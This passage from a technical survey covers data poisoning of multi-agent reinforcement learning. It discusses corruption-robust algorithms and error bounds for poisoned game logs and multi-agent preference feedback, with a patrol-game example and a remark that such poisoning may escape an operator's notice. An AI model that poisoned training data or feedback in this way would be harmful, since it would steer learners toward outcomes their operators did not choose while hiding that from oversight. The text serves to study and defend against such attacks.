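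The agent must also be right about how the poisoner measures the size of its changes. In the patrol game, a guard facing an intruder that always hits B sees −1 for standing at A and −1.1 for standing at B. The poisoner changed only one of these payoffs, but a guard using the defence would assume that it raised one and lowered the other by the same amount, so the true payoffs are not among those the guard considers possible.

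A further problem is that a single-agent defence gives a guarantee for a fixed environment, while a player in a game needs one that holds when the opponent responds. The defended guard would stand at each site half the time. If the intruder kept hitting B, the guard's true average loss would fall from 1 to $1/2$. But an intruder that knew the true payoffs would switch to A, and the guard would again lose 1 on average.

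### Learning a game from a partly corrupted log

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) measure success by how much the players could gain by responding to each other. If $V^{*,\nu}$ is the first player's value from its best response to the second player's strategy $\nu$, and $V^{\pi,*}$ is the value of its own strategy $\pi$ against the second player's best response, the error is

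$$V^{*,\nu} - V^{\pi,*}$$

The error is zero exactly when the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. For example, if both players toss coins in the patrol game, the guard could reduce its average loss to $1/2$ by always standing at A, and the intruder could raise it to 1 by always hitting A. The error is therefore $1/2$.

Nika and colleagues limit the share of the log that the poisoner can corrupt, without assuming that it has a particular target. The poisoner may inspect all the records and replace a share $\epsilon$ of them with anything, including false states and actions. Even a small share can do considerable harm if the poisoner concentrates it on one outcome. Suppose a log contains each outcome of the patrol game equally often, and the poisoner replaces some of the rewards for a defended hit on B with −2. A guard that relies on the average logged rewards then stands at A too rarely.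 If the poisoner corrupts 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the log, the guard's average loss against the best-responding intruder rises by about 0.02, 0.10 or 0.24, respectively.

In this case the guard could ignore the false rewards by using the median for each outcome instead of the average. When rewards are noisy, however, some false records can look like ordinary bad luck. Nika and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a game with $H$ steps and $d$ features in which, with probability at least $1/4$, the algorithm has an error of order $Hd\epsilon$. Collecting more data does not remove this error if the corrupted share $\epsilon$ stays the same.

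Their own algorithm works backwards from the last step. It estimates the Q values with regression that resists outliers, then subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the first player's estimates and adds one to the second player's. Each player therefore assumes the worst about outcomes with little reliable data. The algorithm then finds a Nash equilibrium for each player's estimates, keeps only that player's strategy from it, and moves to the previous step.

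The table gives the part of the error that comes from corruption, leaving out constants and logarithms. Another part shrinks as the log grows.

| What the log must cover | What the poisoner may corrupt | Error from corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Every direction of the features, even after corruption | Everything | $H^2 d\,\epsilon$ |
| The equilibrium and one-player deviations, even after corruption | Rewards and next states | $H^2 d\,\epsilon$ |
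| The same, but only before corruption | Everything | $H^2 d^{3/2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$ |
| The same, and no feature vector is close to zero | Everything | $H^2 d^{3}\,\epsilon$ |

The difference between $\epsilon$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is large in practice. Reducing the corrupted share from 4 to 1 per cent cuts an error proportional to $\epsilon$ to a quarter, but only halves an error proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

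All the bounds require the log to contain more than equilibrium play. A single learner needs data only on a good policy, because it can avoid actions the log doesn't cover. In a game, a pair of strategies is stable only if neither player would gain by deviating alone. If the log of the patrol game contained only nights when the guard stood at A and the intruder hit B, a learner could not infer whether the guard would do better at B. The learner needs data on the same one-player deviations that the monitor has to audit.

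The learner also needs a rough estimate of how much of the log is corrupt, unless the data cover everything well. Nika and colleagues show that without this estimate, any algorithm that learns well from clean data can be badly wrong in at least one of two games. The few records of a rare outcome might all be false, so using them can mislead the learner, but always discarding them would lose genuine evidence.

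A limit on the corrupted share does not suit every kind of poisoning. In an earlier example, the log held 100 records for each outcome of the patrol game, and the poisoner wanted the target to be dominant in every plausible game. It would have to alter the rewards in at least 46 per cent of the records, or 22 per cent if the log held 10,000 records of each outcome. Bounds that grow with the corrupted share guarantee little at such levels.

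### Preferences from several agents

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer defence for any number of agents, whose interests need not be opposed. Each record in the log contains two trajectories and, for each agent, a label indicating which is better for it, but no rewards. The probability of a label depends on the difference between the agent's total rewards in the two trajectories. The poisoner may replace a share $\epsilon$ of the records.

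The method first estimates each agent's rewards with a version of logistic regression that trims suspicious records. Since some error remains, it keeps a range of possible rewards for each agent. It then uses high and low estimates of the Q values to gauge how much each agent could gain by deviating from a joint policy, and it picks the policy with the smallest total gain across agents.

With $n$ agents, the error from corruption grows almost in proportion to $n\epsilon$ if the log covers everything well. If the log covers only a Nash equilibrium and its one-player deviations, the error grows as $n\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Both versions need an impractical amount of computation. If a coarse correlated equilibrium is enough, a much faster algorithm achieves the same $n\sqrt{\epsilon}$ dependence.

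The faster algorithm has a weaker guarantee, because in a coarse correlated equilibrium a player may prefer a different action after seeing the one recommended to it. The bounds also assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Nika and colleagues describe theirs as the first systematic study of corrupted data in this setting, so there is little to compare it with.

### Evidence from outside simulation

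The evidence that a poisoner can install an equilibrium among several learning agents consists of theorems and simulations. Ma, Wu and Zhu tested their methods only on simulated agents, as did Liu and Lai.

The chatbot Tay is a real case of people corrupting a system through its feedback, but Tay was a single system, and its users did not steer several learners into a stable joint behaviour. Tashman and Cherkaoui write that rewards in radio networks could be tampered with through hijacked feedback links or misbehaving devices, but they only simulated their attacks.

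A lack of reported incidents would be only weak evidence that none have happened. An operator who recorded every reward in the poisoned patrol game would see that the guard always stands at A and always receives its true payoff.
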